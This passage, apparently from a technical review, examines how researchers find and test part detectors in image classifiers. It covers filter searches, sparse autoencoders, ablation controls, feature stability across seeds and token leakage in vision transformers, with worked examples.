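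For the human test, two annotators looked at the ten images of each class that activated a filter most strongly. If at least seven of the ten highlighted regions showed the same thing, they named it. For an average class, 7% of the 256 filters responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, mostly colours, textures, pieces of parts or groups of parts. The annotators saw no common theme in most of the others. They also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as bicycle spokes and car grilles. This test is more lenient than average precision because it leaves out the filter's weaker responses. It is also roughly how researchers had been inspecting filters by eye.

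Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then measured how much each filter contributed to the class score by switching it off. Only about 9 of the 256 filters had a large effect on any one class. Of these influential filters, 40% were part-like, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 30% responded to something else the annotators could name, usually pieces of parts or several parts together, and 18% responded to nothing they could name. An average class had about 18 part-like filters, but only about four of them were influential. The other 14 might be detectors that the decision doesn't use, or duplicates that can replace one another.

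### Parts spread over many units

A part may also lack its own filter because the network encodes it across many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, proposed that CNNs encode parts by *populations* of units. At each position in a layer, a network has one activation per filter. Wang and colleagues treated these activations as a vector, collected the vectors from many photographs of one kind of vehicle, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. They called each cluster a "visual concept". To use one as a detector, they marked every position where the vector was close enough to the cluster's centre.

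They compared the clusters with single filters in VGG-16 and with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples from the same activations. The test was to find marked points on cars. These are some of the average precision scores, out of 100.

| Point on the car | Best single filter | Best cluster | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Headlight | 38 | 41 | 76 |
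| Rear window | 30 | 27 | 37 |
| Average of all seven points | 38 | 45 | 58 |

With a finer set of 35 car parts, the clusters' advantage was larger, at 53 compared with 36. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched over combinations of filters and also found that combining them helped. The average score rose from 19.0 for the best single filter to 24.2 for the best combination, which contained 19 filters on average. For some parts, such as a person's head, no combination did better than one filter alone.

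Many clusters matched two to four parts that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows, and others matched sky or railway tracks. It is also unclear how much a good cluster reveals about the network, because clustering can find recurring patterns in any set of vectors, including raw pixels. Wang and colleagues showed that information about a wheel is spread over many filters, but they didn't test whether later layers respond to a cluster as a unit, so they didn't show that the network represents the wheel by the pattern across those filters.

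Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at the connections as well as the activations. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, they found a unit that responds to cars. Its weights connect it to window detectors at the top of its field and to wheel detectors at the bottom. This is the old parts-to-objects account of CNNs, and here it rests on better evidence than a set of highlighted images because the weights are the mechanism itself. However, the essay describes the car detector only briefly. The feature it examines most thoroughly is much simpler, a family of units that detect curves. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence for those:

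- images generated to maximise the unit's response contain curves
- so do the photographs that activate it most
- it responds as expected to artificial curves
- when they rotate a curve, the response passes to the unit for the next orientation
- the incoming weights form a recognisable method for detecting curves
- later units use it to detect circles and spirals
- a copy with weights set by hand behaves much like the original

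They suggest using the same tests for other features, but acknowledge that some of the tests take a lot of effort for something as complex as a dog's head.

In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and think it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can still separate the two signals.

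### Sparse autoencoders

All of these studies examined older CNNs, designed between 2012 and 2015. Current searches mostly examine vision transformers, and because of superposition they use a *sparse autoencoder* instead of starting from single units. This is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives typical sizes. The vector *x* for one image patch has 768 numbers, and the autoencoder turns it into a list *z* of 8,192 feature activations, from which it reconstructs the original:

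*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*z* + *b*ₔ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to keep the reconstruction *x̂* close to *x*, while a penalty on the size of *z* pushes most of the 8,192 activations to zero. Other versions keep only the *k* largest activations. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original 768-dimensional space.

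An autoencoder can separate parts that share units. For example, a layer with two units might encode "wheel" as (1, 0), "ear" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "beak" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit changes with all three parts and the second with both the ear and the beak, so neither unit identifies a single part. An autoencoder with one feature per direction takes the dot product of each direction with the activations. A patch with a strong ear signal has activations (−1, 1.73), which give −1 for wheel, 2 for ear and −1 for beak. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only the ear feature is active.

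Researchers then look for a part detector among features, as they did among filters. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) criticises earlier studies for looking mostly at late layers and relying on example pictures. It instead uses autoencoders trained on every layer of three vision transformers.

### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Transformers add a difficulty that did not arise in the older overlap tests. Attention mixes information from different patches, so a feature may fire on one patch because of what is in another. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found such features in CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained on images and text. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor.

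Their method, *Causal Feature Explanation*, traces a feature's activation back through the autoencoder and the transformer, assigning each input patch a share of it. For "Despair", it attributed the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to Han and colleagues, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature responds to an open mouth only when eyes and a nose are also present, so they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. An overlap test could easily have labelled it a mouth detector. They mention this example only briefly and report no measurements for it.

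To check the method in general, they ran *insertion tests*. They started with a blank image, added patches from the original photograph in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. Adding patches in order of credit restored it much faster than adding them in order of how strongly the feature fired on them. Ranking by credit helped modestly even for features that fire in the expected place. The test shows that the credited patches come closer to being sufficient for the activation, but not that the feature needs them in the whole photograph. It also uses the same kind of unnatural, mostly blank images as the masking methods.

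Most features fired near their cause. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand, and they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. Searching for parts by location would therefore give the right answer for most features in this model, but it wouldn't reveal which answers were wrong. For this reason, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, name a feature after the pixels that cause it. This also works for features of the class token, which has no location in the image.

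### Matches that mislead

A feature may not be a part detector even if it fires on the part and because of the part. In ordinary photographs of the red-winged bird, Classifier 1's redness values match the wing patch perfectly, with an IoU of 1, so the search would label the feature a wing-patch detector. A single photograph containing a red flower would reveal the mistake, because the redness values would be high on the flower too.

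Textures cause the same problem when they occur mainly on one part. Human annotators described a unit in the scene-trained AlexNet as a window detector, while Bau and colleagues' automatic method labelled it "chequered". Both descriptions fit many of the same images. Deciding between them would require images that fit only one, such as chequered tablecloths and single-pane windows, rather than more photographs of buildings.

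In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. If a feature detects striped bellies, it should switch on when the stripes appear. Larger autoencoders matched the human labels better, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably to these changes. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, since a larger set of features offers more chances of a good fit. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

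Other units respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They noticed this because they examined each class separately, whereas someone who tested the filter only on cars would have taken it for a wheel detector. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) describes a method that labels a unit with a logical combination, such as "wheel or leg or paw", if this fits better than any single label. A unit that needs such a label doesn't meet the working definition, which requires a state specific to the part.

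Conversely, several units or features sometimes share one part. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found more than one unit for "head" in a scene classifier. In sparse autoencoders, Klotz and colleagues warn that "striped belly" may split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, neither of which matches the label well. They propose combining features and counting the attribute as present if any of them is active. That works if one feature covers striped bellies on small birds and another covers them on large ones. It doesn't solve their own example, because a plain belly would activate the belly feature, so detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active at once.

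### What an empty search can show

A search that finds no wheel detector shows only that no candidate in that layer matched the label "wheel" closely enough on those photographs. The network may still have one, either in another layer or too specific to match the label. For instance, annotators in the 2016 study found filters for a horse's belly, but PASCAL-Part labels only the whole torso. Bau and colleagues note that their own collection can't reveal a detector for anything it doesn't label.

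Searching a network for single filters or clusters that detect a part can miss much of the information it holds about that part. In Wang and colleagues' headlight results, the best single filter scored 38 and the best cluster 41, but a linear classifier trained on labelled headlights scored 76 using activations from the same network. The classifier combined the activations in a way that neither search had tried. As with any probe, its score doesn't show whether the network itself uses that combination.

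Failing to find a detector for a part is stronger evidence that the network lacks one if the same search works for comparable parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found detectors for wheels and people's heads, which are sometimes fairly small, but not for feet. This is some evidence that the AlexNet they searched had no good foot detector. The evidence would be stronger if a probe trained on labelled feet also failed.

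A search for a part detector can also miss a network that represents parts as objects. If Classifier 3 numbers its groups of squares from left to right, the wing patch may be group 2 in one photograph and group 5 in the next. No unit would then respond consistently to the wing patch, so the search would find no detector for it in Classifier 3, even though that is the only classifier that represents the patch separately from the rest of the bird.

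## Removing a part detector to see whether the decision uses it

To find out whether a decision uses a part detector, an experimenter removes the detector, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and measures the class score. Researchers call this *ablation*. They also use the word for masking part of the photograph, but the two procedures test different things.

### What each kind of removal changes

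Masking the wing patch can change every unit that depends on those pixels, including the wing-patch detector, units that respond to redness and units that respond to the edge of the wing. We therefore can't tell from a fall in the score which units carried the information.

To silence a unit, the experimenter leaves the photograph unchanged, holds the unit at a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many photographs, and runs the later layers. In a CNN, the experimenter normally silences a whole filter at every position. If the score falls, the decision uses that filter's output. But it may not use wing patches, because the filter may also respond to other things.

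When a part is spread over several units, the experimenter can subtract a direction instead. If *h* is the list of activations at one position and *d* is a direction of length one, this formula removes everything that lies along *d*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

With a sparse autoencoder, the experimenter subtracts only what the feature adds, where *z* is the feature's activation:

*h*′ = *h* − *z* *d*

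The two formulas can give different results. In the earlier example, a layer with two units encodes "wheel" as (1, 0), "ear" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "beak" as (−0.5, −0.87). A patch with a strong wheel signal has activations (2, 0). Subtracting everything along the ear direction changes them to (1.5, 0.87), although the patch contains no ear. The autoencoder's ear feature is inactive on this patch, so subtracting it changes nothing. Silencing the second unit would also leave these activations unchanged, but on other patches it would remove most of the ear signal and just as much of the beak signal.

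### Masking the patch and removing the detector together

The experimenter can combine masking the cue with removing the detector to find out whether the cue affects the decision through the detector. Suppose a network scores a photograph of a red-winged bird 9 for "red-winged", but only 2 when a mask covers the patch. The experimenter then removes the detector and measures both scores again. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented numbers.

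| | Patch visible, detector intact | Patch masked, detector intact | Patch visible, detector removed | Patch masked, detector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector carries the cue | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The cue takes another route | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Both routes contribute | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Removal does general damage | 9 | 2 | 4 | −3 |

With the detector intact, masking the patch lowers the score by 7 in all four cases. With the detector removed, masking lowers it by 0, 7, 3 and 7 respectively. The difference between the two drops measures how much of the cue's effect depends on the detector. It is 7 points if the detector carries the whole cue, 4 if both routes contribute, and 0 in the other two cases.

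The bottom row shows why the experimenter needs the masked photographs. Removing the detector lowers the score by 5 whether the patch is visible or hidden, so the loss has nothing to do with the patch. Without the masked photographs, the loss would look like good evidence that the decision uses the detector.

This arithmetic only works with the raw class score. Equal changes in that score can look unequal when measured by probability, which can't fall below zero, or by accuracy, which changes only when another class scores higher than the correct one.

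### Fair comparisons

A drop in the score also means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing something else. The usual control is to silence a random unit, but if that unit is already at zero, silencing it does nothing, whereas silencing a wing-patch detector with an activation of 8 changes the layer. A fairer control changes the layer by a similar amount, either by silencing a unit that is about equally active on the same photographs or by shifting the layer's activations the same distance in a random direction.

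The size of the change also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the detector's activation is 8 when the patch is visible and 1 when it isn't. Setting it to 1 gives the later layers the value they would get from a plain bird. Setting it to 0 lowers it below that value. If half the photographs show red-winged birds, the average activation is 4.5, and setting it to that average removes only half the difference.

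Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such values on a single scale in their work on language models. On their scale, +1 leaves the activation unchanged and −1 replaces it with the activation from the opposite case. For the wing-patch detector, the formula is

λ = (*v* − 4.5) / 3.5

where *v* is the replacement value. The average then gives a dose of 0 and zero gives about −1.3. Two experimenters who both say they removed the detector may therefore have made quite different changes.

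The experimenter should also measure the scores for classes that do not depend on the part, such as species with no red on the wing. If those scores fall as much as the red-winged bird's, the removal has probably damaged something more general than the part detector.

### Single units and single classes

The early studies used whole units and mostly lacked these comparisons. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are also the ones that matter most. They compared a unit's average activation for its strongest class, μ₁, with its average for all other classes, μ₂:

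class selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Morcos and colleagues scored each unit's class selectivity from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. They then silenced units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images increased. The rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10. In the CNN, silencing more selective filters tended to increase error less, a pattern that came mainly from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective filters were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

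This result is weaker evidence about part detectors than it seems. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, and a good part detector can have low class selectivity. For example, an eye detector that responded equally to the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 and not at all to the four vehicle classes would have a class selectivity of only 0.29. They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large loss in one class.

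Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy for each class separately. They took an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

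With so many classes, the worst-affected one might show a fairly large loss whatever the experimenter removes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the layer, which did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units. Removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28 points on average, while removing random groups of units made almost no difference. They could also partly predict which class would be worst affected from what a unit detects. Given only how well each unit matched a list of visual concepts, a simple classifier picked the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of units in networks it had not been trained on.

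In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues also removed a unit that detects wheels, which are parts rather than whole objects like beds. The three classes whose accuracy fell most were ones in which wheels are important parts. This is good evidence that the network used the unit to recognize those classes. But the researchers didn't mask the wheels, so the unit may also have contributed by responding to something else, such as other round shapes on the same vehicles.

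*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a larger experiment on a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. The researchers used training images to rank the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much each mattered for a class, then removed groups of filters and measured the effect on separate images. For "ski resort", they tested how well the network distinguished ski resorts from all other places, where guessing would score 50%.

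| Filters removed | Ski resorts against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important filters respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The last row is a strong control because removing 492 filters presumably changes the layer far more than removing 20, yet it hardly affects accuracy on ski resorts. The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

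The experiment shows convincingly that each class depends on a small group of filters. The evidence that a class depends on detecting snow is weaker, because the researchers chose the filters by how much damage removing them caused and labelled them using the overlap test, which has a low threshold of 0.04.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises another limitation of these experiments. Removing a unit from a trained network can show whether the network relies on it now, but not whether the network needed to learn a unit of that kind. How much a network relies on a unit can also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units does more damage early in training than later. A part detector could in principle be left over from a stage when the network depended on it more.

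### Blurring a region and suppressing its feature

More recent studies remove sparse-autoencoder features, and one of them shows how much the result can depend on whether the experimenter changes the image or the activations. Deepshik Sharma's *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a ConvNeXt that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features by hand, including ones for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and took the 50 image patches that most activated each feature.

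In one experiment, an image ablation, Sharma blurred the patch that the feature had picked out, or a 3 × 3 block of patches around it, and compared the result with blurring a random place in the same photograph. In the other, Sharma left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero, either at its strongest position or at all 49 positions in the layer. The table gives the average drop in the raw score of the correct class.

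| What Sharma changed | Chosen region or feature | Random region or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Image: one patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| Image: 3 × 3 patches blurred | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Activations: feature removed at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Activations: feature removed at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 |

Blurring the larger region changed the network's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random regions. Removing the feature never changed the answer. Removing a feature everywhere had about 2% of the effect of blurring the 3 × 3 region. The features were therefore good at finding regions that matter, but the classifier needed hardly any of them individually.

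Part of this contrast comes from the design. The layer is the last one before the network averages its 49 positions, so the effect of removing a feature at one position is divided by 49 before it reaches the classifier. The larger blur covers up to 18% of the photograph and can remove several parts at once. Still, even complete removal had little effect, and later layers could hardly have compensated, because only the averaging and the final classifier remained. Most of the evidence for the class must therefore have been in other features.

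The random-feature control is weak. Most of the autoencoder's features are probably inactive on any given patch, so removing one at random usually changes nothing, and a drop of 0.000 is expected. A better control would remove other features that were equally active. Sharma did account for the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction by using the network's output on reconstructed activations, with no feature removed, as the baseline for measuring drops.

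The study covers three of the four conditions in the wing-patch example. It omits photographs with both the region blurred and the feature removed, so it can't show how much of the small drop of 0.098 came from that region.

### Editing the weights

Removing a feature can also have a very large effect. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the last set of activations in a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes, including churches, petrol pumps and chain saws. Flovik then used the features to change the classifier's final weights permanently. If *c* is the size of a feature's entry for one unit, each weight *w* from that unit becomes

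*w*′ = *w* × max(0, 1 − α|*c*|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other classes. Accuracy didn't decline steadily as α increased. It stayed high and then fell sharply, so a weaker edit could have given the false impression that the network didn't need the feature.

The church feature stands for a class, though, and Flovik chose it because it was the most active feature for churches in the layer that feeds the final scores, so it is not surprising that suppressing it stops the network from recognising churches. A "tower" feature, which responds to both church towers and tall, column-shaped petrol pumps, is closer to a part. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other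 features, such as stained glass and steeples. That is plausible, but testing it would require suppressing those features together with the tower feature.

The edit is also less precise than subtracting a feature. It weakens everything that passes through the units the feature uses, regardless of whether the feature's entries are positive or negative. In the two-unit example, suppressing "ear" with α = 1 would halve the weights from the first unit and multiply those from the second by 0.13. Since the entries for "beak" have the same sizes, the edit would weaken "beak" as much as "ear". Features overlap less in a layer with 512 units, and the small effects on other classes suggest that overlap was not a serious problem for the church feature.

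### Whether a second autoencoder gives the same result

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different features if they start from different random seeds. A "wing patch" feature may therefore reflect the autoencoder's training run more than the classifier. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested how often removing a feature has the same effect as removing its nearest counterpart from another run.

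In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on one layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, sampled 128 features from each and paired every feature with a counterpart in the other four, matching them by direction. Li then removed the two features of a pair in separate runs and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. If δ is the change from removing the original feature and δ′ the change from removing its counterpart, then

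error = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A counterpart that changed the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed with all four counterparts, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
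| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the counterparts or used autoencoders whose directions stayed random, so the successes were not due to chance. Similar directions were necessary but not enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching features still failed. Features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Replacing the counterpart with a weighted combination of features raised the number of passes at that layer only from 304 to 345, so the failures did not come mainly from one autoencoder splitting a feature that the other kept whole.

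Flovik's results look more stable than Li's, since suppressing "church" had much the same effect with ten autoencoders that were initialised differently. But Flovik could look for the main church feature in each autoencoder, and a feature that stands for a whole class in the last layer should be easy to find again, whereas Li sampled features without regard to what they responded to.

Removing a feature that fails Li's test still has a real effect on the network, but the failure undermines the claim that the network itself has that feature as a separate component. An experimenter who removes a wing-patch feature should therefore repeat the removal with several autoencoders. Li measured changes in the encoder's output, not in a class decision, so two removals that fail the test might still lower the species score equally.

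### Duplicates, compensation and shared units

Even a well-controlled removal can lead to the wrong conclusion. If the network has two wing-patch detectors and adds only the larger output to the score, removing one has no effect, just as covering one of two marked wings had none. The result would be the same if the cue affected the score in a way unrelated to wing patches.

Training can encourage such duplicates. *Dropout*, a common training method, switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand this by copying information into just enough units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, removing a single unit did much less damage to any class, and fewer units in the layer matched a visual concept. Researchers can account for duplicates by removing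 related units or features together. They also need to compare the result with removing equally large groups of others, because removing enough of any layer will lower the score.

Later units can also compensate for the loss. Suppose the detector normally supplies all 7 points that the cue adds to a score of 9, and also suppresses a backup unit. With the detector removed, the backup supplies 6 points, so the score falls only from 9 to 8. The experimenter would conclude that the detector hardly matters, although it carried the whole cue in the intact network.

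Researchers have studied this effect, called self-repair, mainly in language models. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the neurons that compensated most after the removal of an attention head were mostly ones that normally pushed against the model's answer. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such neurons don't switch on to compensate. They weakened the main signal by degrees in four language models that were judging statements true or false, and found that the contributions of 68 out of 81 later components changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 had opposed the signal all along, and their opposition shrank with it. In the bird classifier, a detector might add 10 points to the score and cause an opposing unit to subtract 3. Removing the detector would then lower the score by 7, which is its net effect but less than its own output. These experiments don't show how common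 either kind of compensation is in image classifiers.

A unit that responds to several parts causes the opposite mistake. If the wing-patch detector also responds to legs, removing it may lower the red-winged bird's score because the network has lost information about the legs. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, others for only a few and some for none. In the VGG-16 that recognised places, the filters that best matched a visual concept also tended to matter for many classes, so even a clearly labelled detector may not be specific to the class under study.

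Accuracy can hide or exaggerate this kind of damage because it also depends on the scores of competing classes. When Flovik suppressed the tower feature, accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, apparently because the feature had counted against them. Similarly, a red-winged bird could be misclassified as another species because that species' score had risen, even if its own stayed the same. Measuring the raw scores of both species, with the wing patch visible and masked, would show whether this had happened.

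## Checking whether a part's features come from the part

The working definition requires a part's state to depend on the part's own pixels. In a vision transformer, researchers usually look for the state of a bird's beak in the patch tokens that lie on the beak. But attention lets every token take in information from the whole image, so those tokens may also contain information about the legs, the wings or the sky. *Leakage* is information from other regions that gets into the features researchers attribute to one region.

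### How leg colour reaches a beak token

Suppose a bird has red legs, the leg token has a value of 1 for "red legs", and the beak token attends to the leg token with a weight of 0.1. Attention then adds 0.1 to the beak token. A linear probe can multiply this weak signal by ten, so it can read the colour of the legs from the beak token if there isn't too much noise. Training doesn't discourage this mixing, because it rewards correct answers, and a token that describes the whole bird may be as useful for that as one that describes only the beak.

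When a probe finds "black beak" in the beak tokens, the information may therefore come from the beak's pixels or from black legs, which help predict the beak's colour. If it comes from the legs, the network doesn't have the kind of beak state that the working definition requires.

Some studies suggest that tokens mix less than they could. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that patch tokens stay local until the last layer, which spreads information across all of them. After that layer, a single patch token classifies 75.75% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, on average. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), probes on single patch tokens classified images poorly, probably because the tokens had stayed local. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that a probe on an ordinary patch token identified 15.5% of aircraft, compared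 with 73.3% for a few outlier patch tokens and 84.6% for the class token. When the researchers added a register, a spare token that belongs to no patch, it took over the outliers' role.

These results don't rule out leakage between parts, because a token can contain too little information to identify an aircraft but enough to predict the colour of its tail. A part also covers many tokens, and averaging them reduces noise, which makes a weak signal easier to detect. The direct test is whether the tokens of one part can be used to predict the properties of another.

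### Part specificity

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, ran this check on CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People have labelled the photographs with yes-or-no attributes, and 248 of these, such as "blue wing" and "hooked bill", each describe one of seven parts. A part-discovery program divided each bird into regions, and the researchers matched the regions to the seven parts using marked points on the birds. They then trained a linear probe on each region's features to predict the attributes of all seven parts.

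*Part specificity* is the gain from using the right region. For a part *g*, such as the head,

PS(*g*) = (average score for *g*'s attributes from regions that match *g*) − (average score for *g*'s attributes from all other regions)

The score is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. The overall result is the mean of PS(*g*) over all parts. If head features predict head attributes with a score of 0.50 and wing features predict them with a score of 0.48, the part specificity of the head is 0.02.

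A low value doesn't prove leakage, because the parts of a bird are correlated. Blue wings often go with a blue head, so a person who saw only the wing could guess the head's colour fairly well. To separate this correlation from leakage, Aniraj and colleagues computed the features in two ways.

In *late masking*, the network processes the whole photograph, and the researchers then average the final tokens that lie inside the region. These tokens have already exchanged information with the rest of the image. In *early masking*, the region's tokens can exchange information only with one another, in every layer. The researchers add a term *M* to the attention formula:

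attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*D* + *M*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, and *D* is the length of a query. *M*(*i*, *j*) is 0 if tokens *i* and *j* belong to the same region and −∞ otherwise. Softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero, so tokens in different regions can't exchange information. Each region also gets its own copy of the class token.

With early masking, wing features can predict the colour of the head only from the wing's own pixels. Their score therefore measures the real correlation between the parts, and any further success with late masking must have another source. Here are some invented scores for head attributes:

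| | From head features | From wing features | Part specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late masking | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Early masking | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The wing's pixels alone are worth 0.40, and leakage adds the other 0.08.

When DINOv3, a recent transformer trained without labels, was tested with late masking, its wing features predicted head attributes almost as well as its head features did, and its head features predicted wing attributes almost as well as its wing features did. With early masking, features from the correct part predicted clearly better. Averaged over all seven parts, DINOv3's part specificity was 0.019 with late masking and 0.070 with early masking.

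### Birds, faces and X-rays

Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test on other networks and on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing a hat". The table gives the part specificity of seven of the networks. The last three were trained in ways meant to make their features more local.

| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
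|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | not tested | 0.056 | not tested |
| SAM | 0.017 | not tested | 0.094 | not tested |

The evidence from faces is much stronger. Early masking multiplied part specificity for faces by 4 to 15, depending on the network. Aniraj and colleagues put the increase for birds at about three times, but the individual results range from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3 and average closer to two. They attribute the difference between the collections to how strongly the attributes of different parts are correlated. The colour of a bird's head is a good predictor of the colour of its wings, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.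 Real correlation therefore keeps part specificity low for birds even without leakage. Local training helped a little in some cases, most clearly for SAM on faces, but SAM's part specificity of 0.094 is far below the 0.24 to 0.27 that the other networks reached with early masking.

Early masking isn't a perfect control. The networks were trained on whole images, so they may not extract everything a lone wing's pixels reveal about the head, and the comparison would then count some real correlation as leakage. (Poorer features could also lower the scores for the right part, which would have the opposite effect.) The part-discovery program also used the whole photograph to draw each region's outline, so the shape and position of an isolated wing region can still reveal the bird's pose. Neither problem seems large enough to account for a fourfold to fifteenfold difference on faces.

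A third test used chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. For each finding, the researchers identified the region that predicted it most strongly and checked whether that region overlapped the radiologists' outline at all. With RAD DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, the overlap rate rose from 0.53 with late masking to 0.62 with early masking. The increase came largely from pneumothorax (collapsed lung), for which the rate rose from 0.40 to 0.90. For lung lesions, the rate fell from 0.43 to 0.36.

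Aniraj and colleagues also trained a two-stage model, in which one transformer finds the parts and a second processes each part alone. One version raised the overlap rate from 0.58 to 0.76. They credit this to the absence of leakage, but another version with equally strict masks scored 0.56. The successful version differed in how the second stage's errors adjusted the masks, and it produced larger masks. A larger mask is more likely to touch the radiologists' outline by chance, so some of the improvement may come from mask size rather than the absence of leakage.

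Strict separation also reduced accuracy on faces, where the second stage alone scored 63.5 out of 100 and an ordinary single-stage model scored 72.0. The two were about equally good at predicting bird attributes (34.2 and 34.7). The ordinary model evidently got some of its accuracy on faces from outside the relevant part.

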